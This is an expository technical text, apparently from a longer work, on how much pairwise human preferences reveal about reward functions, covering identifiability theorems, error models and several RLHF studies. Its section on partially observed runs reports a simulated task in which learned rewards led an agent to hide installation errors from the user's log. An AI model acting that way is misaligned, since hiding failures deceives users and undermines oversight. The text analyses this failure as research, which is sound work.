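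The original gamble, without t0, lies at the other bound. None of its fragments combines two nonzero rewards, so any positive reward for winning and any negative reward for losing give the same ranking. The gamble illustrates this bound better than the paper's example, which has only one nonzero reward, so every permitted change is a scaling. With t0 included, the gamble falls between the bounds. If we fix the scale by setting the reward for leaving t0 to 2, the ranking implies that the reward for winning is between 2 and 20 and the reward for losing is below −2.2.

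For whole runs, Skalse and colleagues prove only one of the bounds. An error-free ranking does not change under k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling or a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.11). This follows because anyone who knows the Boltzmann probabilities can work out the ranking by checking which of them exceed one half, so the ranking cannot contain more information than the probabilities. In some processes, other changes also preserve the ranking. For example, lowering the reward for winning from 11 to 9 leaves it unchanged, but is not one of the listed changes or a combination of them. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact class open and suggest that a full description may need kinds of change that nobody has defined yet.

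For a finite set of runs, the matrix of difference rows determines the class. Without errors, the product of each row and the rewards only has to have the right sign, or be zero for a tie, so the class is the set of solutions to a list of inequalities and equations. In the gamble, whole runs give the same ranges as fragments for the rewards for winning and losing, measured from the reward for playing safe, because the constant k is again unknown.

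### Ranking runs that cannot happen

An error-free ranking can contain cardinal information if it covers enough sequences. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards of the form R(s,a) and rankings of all infinite sequences of state-action pairs, including those that are impossible under the dynamics. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions produce the same ranking, then the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant.

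A sequence that repeats one state-action pair forever has the return R(s,a)/(1 − γ), so the rewards too can differ only by a positive factor and a common constant. Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. The ranking therefore determines the reward function up to k-initial potential shaping and positive scaling.

An example with three state-action pairs shows why. Their rewards are 1, x and 0, where x is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. Discounting gives each step a fixed share of the total weight, so the return of a sequence built only from the pairs with rewards 1 and 0 depends on the combined share of the steps with reward 1. When γ = 0.5, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and every number between 0 and 1 is the combined share of some set of steps, as in binary notation. If x is 0.625, a sequence with reward 1 on its first and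 third steps and 0 on the rest is exactly as good as repeating the pair with reward x forever. The ranking contains this tie, which determines x, so the timing of rewards plays the role that probabilities play in a lottery.

If γ is below 0.5, some shares are impossible. With γ = 0.4, the first step has 60% of the weight and all later steps together have 40%, so no set of steps has a share between 40% and 60%. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition on γ, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose γ is 0.1, and compare rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1 with rewards of 0, 0.7 and 1. At the first step where two sequences differ, the gap is at least 0.3, and all later steps together can offset at most 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 0.11. The first difference therefore decides every comparison, and both reward functions give the same ranking. With middle rewards closer to one half, the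 same argument works for any γ below a third.

The theorem does not contradict the gamble, where γ is 0.9, because the gamble has only six runs to rank. Suppose people could also judge an imaginary run from s0 in which the agent wins and then, one step later, loses. Its return would be 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2 in one case and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in the other. An error-free judge would prefer it to the safe outcome in the first case and be indifferent in the second, which would separate 11 from 9. But winning ends the run, so nobody can record such a sequence. (The theorem itself applies to the expanded gamble, which has separate states "won" and "lost" and rewards of the form R(s,a).)

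Skalse and Abate acknowledge this limitation. If the possible runs branch like a tree and never rejoin, each run ends in a transition that no other run contains, and the reward for that transition can be set to give the run any return. They still prefer to consider all sequences, including impossible ones, because they argue that a reward function which relies on the details of one environment would fail in another. That is a good reason for someone designing rewards, but someone collecting comparisons would have to ask people about impossible runs and trust that they judge these by the same rewards as possible ones.

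The theorem also resolves part of the question that Theorem 3.11 left open. In a process with one state, where the agent can take any action at any step, every sequence is possible. The list in Theorem 3.11 is then complete if γ is at least 0.5.

### Lotteries instead of errors

Lotteries are the classical way to obtain cardinal information from error-free choices. A lottery over trajectories draws one at random with known probabilities, and an error-free judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such preferences determine the utility of the outcomes up to positive scaling and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this to rewards and show that preferences between lotteries determine the reward function up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem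 3.12).

When β is unknown, the log-odds of Boltzmann comparisons give the differences in return only up to a common positive factor. They therefore determine the returns up to a positive factor and an additive constant, just as error-free preferences over lotteries do. So with unlimited data, a learner can infer exactly as much from a judge with Boltzmann errors of unknown size as from an error-free judge of lotteries.

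With limited data, error-free choices about lotteries can reveal much more about the reward than Boltzmann-rational comparisons of outcomes. Suppose playing safe is worth 0, losing is worth −10, and winning is worth either 11 or 9. One error-free answer about whether an even chance of winning or losing is better than playing safe is enough to tell 11 from 9. With Boltzmann errors and β = 0.1, the judge prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if winning is worth 11 and 71% of the time if it is worth 9, and it takes about 500 comparisons to bring the standard error down to half that difference. An error-free judge could also locate the reward for winning precisely. The lottery is exactly as good as playing safe when the chance of winning is 10/21, or 47.6%, if winning is worth 11, and 52.6% if it is worth 9. Each answer halves the range in which this break-even chance could lie,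 so ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point. Real people make errors about lotteries too, which removes much of this advantage.

Choices between lotteries could also give different rewards from the same person's choices between definite outcomes. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, measure utility by how often people choose one option over another, and add the condition that an even-chance wager lies halfway between its two prizes. People should then choose the better prize over the wager as often as they choose the wager over the worse prize. In the gamble, an even chance of winning or losing has an expected return of 0.5, which is 10.5 points from each outcome, so with β = 0.1 people should make each of these choices 74% of the time. Someone who dislikes risk would choose the win over the wager more often than that,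 and the wager over the loss less often.

### Other kinds of error

Any strictly increasing function F can replace the logistic formula without changing the equivalence classes, as long as the learner knows F. If the probability of choosing the first run is F(G1 − G2), the learner can invert F to turn each probability into a difference in return, as it can for the Boltzmann rule with a known β. Christiano and colleagues used such a rule, with a 10% chance of a random answer. With β = 0.1, it lowers the probability of choosing the win over the safe outcome from 75% to 72.5%, and a reward of 9 for winning would lower it further, to 69%.

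Noisy choices with a constant error rate, by contrast, reveal only the order of the outcomes, just as error-free choices do. If people make a mistake 10% of the time however large the difference is, they choose the win over the safe outcome 90% of the time, whether the win is worth 11 or 9.

Errors may also disappear above a certain difference. Davidson and Marschak recall an old rule from psychophysics that differences are equal if people notice them equally often, unless they notice them always or never. Someone who always prefers six cents to five also always prefers a fortune to nothing, though the second difference is much larger. The learner can sometimes work out large differences from small ones. Suppose people in the gamble never make mistakes about differences of 5 points or more. Errors then occur only in the three pairs that compare the same outcome reached from t0 and from s0,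 where the differences are 0.9 for the win, 2 for the safe outcome and 3 for the loss. If the learner sets the reward for playing safe to 0, the reward for leaving t0 is 2. Delay reduces the value of each outcome by a tenth, so the reward w for winning satisfies 2 − 0.1w = 0.9, which gives w = 11. The same calculation with a difference of 3 gives a reward of −10 for losing.

Assuming the wrong function F distorts the sizes of the inferred differences. Suppose people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 16 points, while the learner assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1. People choose win over safe 75.4% of the time, safe over lose 73.4% and win over lose 90.5%. The learner interprets these as differences of 11.2, 10.2 and 22.6 points. The first two add up to 21.4 rather than 22.6, so the data fail the cycle test. But a learner that has data on only two of the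 three pairs can fit both perfectly, so the data don't reveal the error.

| Pairs compared | Learned reward for winning | Learned reward for losing | Average advantage of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| win and safe, safe and lose | 11.2 | −10.2 | 0.5 |
| safe and lose, win and lose | 12.4 | −10.2 | 1.1 |
| win and safe, win and lose | 11.2 | −11.4 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the learner recommends the wrong action. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain how the choice of pairs affects the result in general. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of difference between probability distributions) averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that are compared more often therefore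 count for more. If the true choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, this weighting makes no difference with unlimited data, because one set of scores fits every pair. Otherwise, the learned rewards depend partly on how often each pair appears.

The distortion grows with the difference between the runs. Under the same normal errors, people choose a run that is 64 points worse only about 3 times in 100,000, and the learner infers a difference of 104 points. Baccelli and Mongin make the related point that utilities over lotteries are cardinal only relative to the format of the representation, which in their case is expected utility. For comparisons of runs, the format is the function F, so the differences the learner infers are only as reliable as its assumption about F.

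A learner that knows only that F is increasing can still compare probabilities. Davidson and Marschak define utility so that people choose a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when the difference in utility between a and b is at least as large as that between c and d. In the gamble, people choose win over safe more often than safe over lose, so the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, and "risk" is the better action. If winning were worth 9, the order of the two probabilities would be reversed. Comparing all fifteen probabilities shows that the gain is between 1 and 1.11 times the loss. This range is enough to choose an action in an even gamble but not in one with a 48% chance of winning, where the gain would have to be at least 1.083 times the loss to justify "risk".

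Some choice data do not fit any increasing function of the difference in utility, so replacing the logistic formula with another such function would not help. For three options, Davidson and Marschak show that a utility function exists exactly when the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if people choose a over b and b over c at least half the time, they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. Xing's example with three items violates it, because people choose B over C 88% of the time but A over C only 60%.

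The learner does not need to know F if the set of options is rich enough. Gerard Debreu gave suitable conditions in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), and Davidson and Marschak list them. If people choose b over a with probability at least q, and c over a with probability at most q, there must be an option that they choose over a with probability exactly q. If they choose a over b at least as often as c over d, they must choose a over c at least as often as b over d. Finally, the probability of choosing x over z must depend continuously on the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z. Under these conditions, the utilities are unique up to a positive factor and an additive constant, as they are when the learner knows that the errors are logistic but does not know β.

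The gamble has only six runs, which is too few to meet the first of these conditions. A process with one state and two actions that have different rewards and can be repeated freely can meet all of them if γ is at least 0.5 and F is continuous, because the returns of its runs then include every value between the lowest and the highest.

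## When people judge decisions or beliefs instead of outcomes

An agent that buys a lottery ticket and wins has probably made a poor decision with a good result. People who compare returns would rank this run above one in which the agent kept its money. Other people might judge how well the agent chose, or might see only part of a run and have to guess how it turned out. Either difference changes the log-odds of their preferences, and therefore which reward functions are equivalent, even if people still make Boltzmann errors and the learner knows exactly how they judge.

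### Scores for decisions

Let V*(s) be the expected return of the best policy from state s, and let Q* be the Q-function of that policy. The optimal advantage of action a in state s is

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

The best action in each state has an advantage of zero. Any other action has a negative advantage, equal in size to the expected return the agent gives up by taking it. Knox and colleagues call this lost return "regret". In their regret model, people score a fragment by the discounted sum of its advantages, and the log-odds of choosing one fragment over another equal β times the difference between their scores.

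In the gamble, V*(s0) is 0.5, so "risk" has an advantage of 0 and "safe" has an advantage of −0.5. The action in t0 has an advantage of 0 because it is the only one available.

A third score, the change in expected return, comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). It is the reward collected in a fragment, plus V* of the state where the fragment ends, minus V* of the state where it begins. For a whole run, this equals the return minus V* of the initial state.

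| Run | Return | Summed advantages | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, safe | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| s0, win | 11 | 0 | 10.5 |
| s0, lose | −10 | 0 | −10.5 |
| t0, safe | 2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| t0, win | 11.9 | 0 | 9.45 |
| t0, lose | −7 | 0 | −9.45 |

With β = 0.1, people who judge decisions choose the win over the safe outcome 51% of the time, compared with 75% for people who judge returns. People who judge decisions choose a win over a loss half the time, because both follow from the same decision. The change in expected return includes luck, so it is much higher for a win than for a loss. In a process without random transitions, it always equals the summed advantages.

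### What judgements of decisions determine

As with returns, the log-odds give the learner every run's score up to an additive constant. Here, however, the learner can find the constant because the highest score must be zero. No run can score above zero, and a run of only best actions scores exactly zero.

The learner can then work out the advantage of each action. If the agent can reach a state s in n steps, the highest-scoring runs that share those n steps take only best actions from s onwards. If the agent instead takes action a in s and only best actions after that, the score changes by γⁿA*(s,a), and dividing this change by γⁿ gives the advantage. In the gamble, the best score from t0 is 0 and the score for playing safe is −0.45. Dividing the difference by 0.9 gives "safe" an advantage of −0.5.

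This calculation needs only runs that share a start, so comparing runs with different starts adds no information. Fragments of equal length are also enough, although they caused problems when people judged returns. Take the earlier example of a direct exit and a two-step detour. If the exit loses 10 points and each detour step loses 4, people who judge decisions would score the exit 2 points below the first step of the detour. If the losses are 13 and 7, they would score it 1 point above. Comparing the returns of single steps could not distinguish these cases, because the exit loses 6 points more than a detour step in both.

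Two reward functions have the same advantages exactly when they differ by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution (Lemma C.1 of Skalse and colleagues). Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same, so it doesn't change Q*, V* or the advantages. Potential shaping lowers both Q*(s,a) and V*(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same.

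For the converse, suppose that R and R' have the same advantages, and let V'* be the best expected return under R'. Shape R with the potential Φ = V* − V'*, which is zero in terminal states. The new Q-function is

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) + V'*(s) = A*(s,a) + V'*(s),

which is also the Q-function of R'. Since reward functions with the same Q-function differ only by a redistribution, R' is a redistribution of the shaped R. If people judge only runs from initial states, the class also includes a mask of unreachable transitions.

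Two actions in the same state differ by the same amount in advantage as in Q-value. People who judge decisions therefore choose between them with the same log-odds as a Boltzmann-rational policy, so their choices and the policy leave the same ambiguity about the reward function.

Judgements of decisions place only one condition on the gamble's four rewards: the average of the rewards for winning and losing must be 0.5 higher than the reward for playing safe. This leaves three free numbers, whereas comparisons of returns left only one. The reward for leaving t0 could be 100, and losing could have a higher reward than winning, without changing people's choices.

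The best action can still be identified because its advantage is zero. Knox and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that judgements of decisions always determine the set of optimal policies, even if people make no errors and the learner doesn't know γ. The highest-ranked fragments are exactly those with only best actions, so the learner needs only the top of the ranking. In the gamble, an error-free judge of decisions ranks both risky outcomes above the safe one if winning is worth 11 and below it if winning is worth 9. An error-free judge of returns gives the same ranking in both cases. Knox and colleagues explain this difference by pointing out that a decision is a lottery over its outcomes.

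When people make errors, finding the best action can take more comparisons if they judge decisions instead of returns. If β = 0.1, people prefer "risk" to "safe" 51.2% of the time when winning is worth 11 and 48.8% of the time when it is worth 9. It would take about 1,600 comparisons to bring the standard error down to half that difference, whereas about 500 comparisons of returns would distinguish the two values equally well. This assumes that β is the same for both kinds of judgement, which may not be true.

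When people judge whole runs by the change in expected return, each run's score is its return minus V* of its initial state, and the class of reward functions that give the same preferences is intermediate. Potential shaping lowers the return and V* of the initial state by the same amount, so it does not affect the score. A redistribution changes the returns of individual runs but not V*, so people's choices reveal it. The only other change that choices cannot reveal is a mask of unreachable transitions. This is because two reward functions that give the same scores have returns that differ by a constant for each initial state, which is the same condition as in the earlier result for runs that share a start.

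A learner can also mistake judgements of decisions for comparisons of returns. It then learns the advantages themselves. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that using the exact advantages as rewards preserves the optimal policies.

### Which rule people follow

The regret model is plausible because short clips often have similar returns even when one shows much better behaviour. If a van receives the same fuel penalty on every move, a clip of it driving towards its destination has the same return as a clip of it driving away, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

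Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the run. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long.

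The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 judgements.

The researchers gave the models the true rewards and fitted only the scale. They then scored each model on held-out data by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices.

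| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability for every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than return, but neither model predicted them well. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagreed. This made the test more informative, but regret's advantage might be smaller for clips drawn at random.

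The fitted mixture gave separate weights to a clip's return and to V* of its first and last states. Relative to a weight of 1 for the return, the last state had a weight of 0.94 and the first state −0.53. The regret model requires 1 for the last state and −1 for the first, and the return model requires 0 for both. People therefore took almost full account of where a clip ended but gave where it began only about half the weight that the regret model requires. If people followed these weights exactly, shaping would change their choices, because a difference in potential between the starting states of two clips would count about half as much as under the return model.

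Nothing in the game was random, so regret and the change in expected return were the same, and the study doesn't show whether people ignore luck. The results support the view that people consider a clip's first and last states, and that some potential shaping therefore leaves their preferences unchanged. They are no evidence that redistribution also leaves preferences unchanged.

Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models, but the researchers had already excluded the people most likely to answer at random. With the fitted weights, a Boltzmann judge would prefer hitting a sheep in far fewer than one in a million choices, yet 35 of the 85 people who passed the test of the rules preferred it at least once.

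Knox and colleagues also tested how well agents performed with the learned rewards, first in 100 simulated games where each model received 30 comparisons that followed its own rule. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy in 83 games and the return model in 73. With the human data, both models led to near-optimal policies when the training set was large, but the regret model did so more often when it was small. The return model had initially done worse than an agent that moved at random. In the first batch of pairs, both clips contained the same number of moves before the end of the run, which hid the penalty for each move, so the researchers collected extra pairs in which one clip ended earlier.

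### Changing how people judge

If people can judge paths in more than one way, a designer might be able to choose how they judge, and therefore which equivalence class applies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a similar delivery game. They showed some participants the return or regret of each path, trained others to calculate one of these scores, and changed only the question for a third group. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge returns, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage people to judge decisions, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

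The table shows how often people's choices matched the target score, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Match with return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
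| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four methods moved people significantly towards judging returns. Only two of them, showing the score and training in the same game, also moved people significantly towards judging decisions. In every control group, choices already matched regret more often than return, as in the 2022 study, so there was less room to move people towards judging decisions. Participants trained to use return also agreed with their rule less, rating it 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret.

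Showing people the score is impractical because it requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training avoids this problem if people can apply the rule to a new game. They did so for returns but not for regret, and those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate. The researchers suspect that having to calculate regret and learn a second game was too tiring.

People trained to follow the assumed rule, judging clips by their returns, did so more consistently than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly. The sample contained few pairs in which one clip ended early. Adding 50 simulated judgements of such pairs improved the results, as the analysis of equal-length fragments would predict.

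Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. A good decision could then end badly, so regret and the change in expected return could differ. In the control group of ten people, choices matched regret 65.9% of the time and the change in expected return 67.8% of the time, too close to show which rule people followed. When people were asked about decision-making, the match with regret was 61.2%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people blame a decision for bad luck and whether their choices hide redistribution.

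Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, because comparing returns reveals that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing regret reveals that buying the ticket was a mistake. Collecting both would help if people made no errors or if data were scarce. With unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of returns between all runs, judgements of decisions would add nothing, since every reward function that fits the comparisons already gives the right advantages on reachable transitions.

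### When people see only part of a run

People may also be unable to see the outcomes they want to judge. For example, a software assistant can run hundreds of commands in the background while its user sees only a short log. Lang and colleagues model a person who sees a sequence of observations, forms a belief about which run produced it, and averages the return over that belief. The log-odds of choosing one sequence over another equal β times the difference between their average returns.

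The matrix B represents the person's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each run. Each entry is the probability that the person gives to that run after seeing those observations. Suppose that in the gamble, people see where a run starts and which action the agent takes in s0, but not whether the agent wins. If they know the true odds, B is as follows.

| What people see | s0 safe | s0 win | s0 lose | t0 safe | t0 win | t0 lose |
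|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, "safe" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, "risk" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t0, "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t0, "risk" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the averages that people compare, which are 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.45. The learner can recover these averages up to a constant, but it can't detect a change in the returns that B maps to zero. The set of such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B. Some reward function must also be able to produce the change, so the change must lie in the image of Γ, the matrix introduced earlier that turns rewards into returns. This image, written im Γ, contains every list of returns that Γ can produce.

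Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues shows that if the learner knows B, the choice probabilities determine the returns up to an additive constant and any change that lies in both ker B and im Γ. When people see everything, B is the identity matrix and its kernel contains only zero, so only the additive constant remains undetermined.

In the gamble, the overlap consists of changes that raise the reward for winning and lower the reward for losing by the same amount. People's choices therefore reveal only the average reward for "risk", so redistribution again can't be detected. Unlike judgements of decisions, these choices still reveal how the starts compare, because people know that t0 comes with an extra reward. This leaves two free numbers in the rewards, the constant k and the division between winning and losing.

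This ambiguity did no harm because people's beliefs matched the true odds. Suppose instead that people optimistically think "risk" wins 70% of the time. They then value "risk" at 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.7. Rewards of 20 for winning and −31 for losing also average 4.7 under this belief, so they lead to the same choices. Under the true odds, "risk" is worth 0.5 with the original rewards but −5.5 with the new ones. Even a learner that knows exactly how optimistic people are cannot tell whether the agent should take the risk. Lang and colleagues contrast this kind of ambiguity with potential shaping, which never changes the optimal policy.

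The overlap can vanish even when people cannot see everything. Suppose they see the outcomes of runs from t0 but not of runs from s0. The kernel of B still contains changes that affect only the hidden outcomes, but no reward function can produce such a change, because the reward for winning contributes to runs from both starts. The visible runs therefore determine the rewards for the hidden runs, whatever people believe about the hidden runs. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full information, which are hard to collect, with many easier ones based on partial information.

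### An experiment with software logs

Lang and colleagues tested the approach in two small simulated tasks, each with two settings for the person's belief. In one task, after installing a graphics driver, an agent can try to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. It can let error messages appear in the log, hide them, or skip the installation. An empty log could mean that it skipped the installation or hid a failure. In the other task, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library. The normal log shows nothing after a success, so the agent can also choose a detailed log, which the person dislikes reading.

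The researchers gave the learner a simulated person's exact choice probabilities. They compared ordinary reward learning, which assumes the person sees everything, with a version that included the correct matrix B.

| Task | Belief about an empty log | Ordinary learning | With the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA | 90% hidden failure | installs, errors visible | skips (optimal) |
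| NumPy | 90% silent success | skips | installs, normal log (optimal) |
| NumPy | 10% silent success | installs, detailed log | installs, normal log (optimal) |

Ordinary learning never found the optimal policy, while modelling the belief found it in three of the four cases. The theorem explains both successes with NumPy, where ker B and im Γ overlap only at zero. It doesn't explain the success with CUDA, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so the person's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. A reward function could therefore rate hiding errors arbitrarily highly and still fit every choice.

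In practice, the learner would know B only approximately. When the overlap contains only zero, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Specifying B is still difficult, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that affect the reward, such as whether an installation worked.

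## What comparisons reveal beyond the optimal policy, and what it means for learning

Designers usually learn a reward function because they want a policy. Many reward functions have the same optimal policies, and people's choices reveal some differences that don't affect the best action, such as how much better winning is than losing. We can find out how much comparisons add by comparing their equivalence class with the classes for several kinds of information about policies.

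### Policies with errors

A learner could watch an agent act instead of asking people to judge its runs. Besides the Boltzmann-rational agent, researchers often use a maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agent, which maximises its return plus an entropy bonus weighted by 1/β. Both agents' log-odds follow the same formula, but the MCE agent's "soft" Q-values include the bonuses it expects later. In the gamble with β = 0.1, this raises the Q-value of leaving t0 from 2.45 to 8.47, because the agent will earn a bonus for randomising in s0. In s0, where no later choice remains, both agents take "risk" 51% of the time.

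The MCE policy leaves the same ambiguity in the reward function as the Boltzmann-rational policy, namely potential shaping and successor-state redistribution (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.3). The proof follows the same steps as the earlier proof for judgements of decisions, with soft Q-values in place of optimal Q-values.

Economists reached a similar result earlier. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the MCE model makes the same predictions as a model from econometrics in which the agent has no taste for randomness but receives a private random bonus for each action. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, for rewards of the form R(s,a), behaviour leaves a potential undetermined. Economists usually fix the potential by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine,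 which has a known cost. In the gamble, knowing the rewards for playing safe and for leaving t0 would show that "risk" has an average reward of 0.5, but not the separate rewards for winning and losing.

### Rankings of policies

A ranking of all policies by expected return contains slightly less information than a noisy policy with a known β. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this theorem, which comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

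The argument resembles the one for lotteries. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted visits to each transition. For any two policies, a third can have visit counts exactly between theirs, just as a lottery lies between its prizes. The ranking therefore determines the expected returns up to a positive factor c and a constant, and the difference F = R' − cR must give every policy the same expected return. Jenner and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when all actions in each reachable state have the same optimal Q-value under F. If V(s) is this shared value, the Bellman equation gives

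E[F(s,a,S')] = V(s) − γE[V(S')].

Potential shaping with Φ = −V has the same average. Whatever remains of F averages zero for every action, so it is a redistribution.

The gamble needs a third action to show what such a ranking adds. Suppose s0 also has "quit", with a reward of −1. A policy that takes "risk" two thirds of the time and quits otherwise has an average reward of ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0, the same as always playing safe. This tie shows that "safe" lies a third of the way down from "risk" to "quit". A learner who knows β can also recover the sizes of the gaps, 0.5 and 1, from a Boltzmann-rational policy.

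### Optimal policies

The optimal policies show only that "risk" is best. They determine the reward function up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations (Theorem 3.2). R' is such a transformation of R if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R'(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R. The number Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new rewards. A designer can choose it freely for each non-terminal state, then set the rewards so that every action that was optimal achieves it and every other action falls short by any amount.

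In the gamble, the average of the rewards for winning and losing only has to exceed the reward for playing safe. Rewards of 40 for leaving t0, −7 for playing safe, 3 for winning and −4 for losing meet this condition.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees a policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action the agent never takes must be suboptimal. Without this assumption, even a reward of zero everywhere would fit any policy.

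### How the classes nest

The table orders the sources of information from most to least informative, assuming that the learner knows β. It leaves out masks.

| What the learner knows | Changes it cannot detect | Free numbers in the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | none | 0 |
| Comparisons of whole runs | k-initial potential shaping | 1 |
| Comparisons of runs with the same start | any potential shaping | 2 |
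| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | shaping and redistribution | 3 |
| Ranking of policies | shaping, redistribution and positive scaling | 4, within one inequality |
| All optimal policies | any optimality-preserving transformation | 4, within one inequality |

On reachable transitions, each class contains the class above it, so the information in one row determines the information in every row below. Comparisons of whole runs are therefore enough to find an optimal policy for the same process. Masks complicate the order slightly, because a policy also specifies what the agent would do in states that no run visits. A learner that sees only runs generated by the policy lacks this information, so Theorem 3.4 of Skalse and colleagues adds a mask of unreachable transitions.

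Comparisons can constrain a reward function much more than a policy does. In the earlier process with 10 states, 3 actions and no terminal states, a reward function has 300 numbers. If every action can lead to every state, a Boltzmann-rational policy places 20 independent conditions on those numbers, because it fixes two differences in Q-value for each state. Comparisons of whole runs from a single initial state place 290. In a deterministic process with a single initial state, the policy and the comparisons give the same information about the rewards of reachable transitions.

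### When the dynamics change

The extra information doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected return in the process where the learner collected its data, but it can matter a great deal if the transition probabilities change, for example when a robot trained in a simulator moves to the real world.

Suppose that the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the true rewards, "risk" is then worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.6 on average, still better than playing safe. If the learner has swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the average is still 0.5 at even odds, but at the new odds it is −0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = −1.6, so an agent with the swapped rewards would play safe. This error could not have been detected from the agent's behaviour before the change, but a few comparisons of a win with a loss would have revealed it.

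Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. Let τ1 be the old transition probabilities and τ2 the new ones, and let L(s,a) be any number for each state s and action a. Any reward function can be redistributed under τ1 so that its average reward under τ2 equals L(s,a) for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

The proof treats each action separately. The new rewards for its successors have to satisfy two linear equations, one that preserves the old average and one that gives L(s,a) under the new probabilities. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. In the gamble, with w for the reward for winning and l for the reward for losing, they are

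0.5w + 0.5l = 0.5 and 0.6w + 0.4l = L,

with the solution w = 5L − 2 and l = 3 − 5L. Setting L = 2.6 gives the true rewards, and L = −1.6 gives the swapped ones. To make "risk" look worth 100 points at the new odds, the rewards would have to be 498 and −497.

The theorem applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy (MCE) policies, no matter how long the learner observes them, because each depends on the rewards only through a Q-function.

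However, the theorem allows rewards of any size, and a small change in the odds does much harm only if the rewards are very large. If the learner knows that playing safe is worth 0 and that every reward is between −20 and 20, then raising the chance of winning to 0.51 leaves the average for "risk" between 0.11 and 0.89, so "risk" is still clearly the better action. At 0.6, the range is −3.4 to 4.4, so either action could be better.

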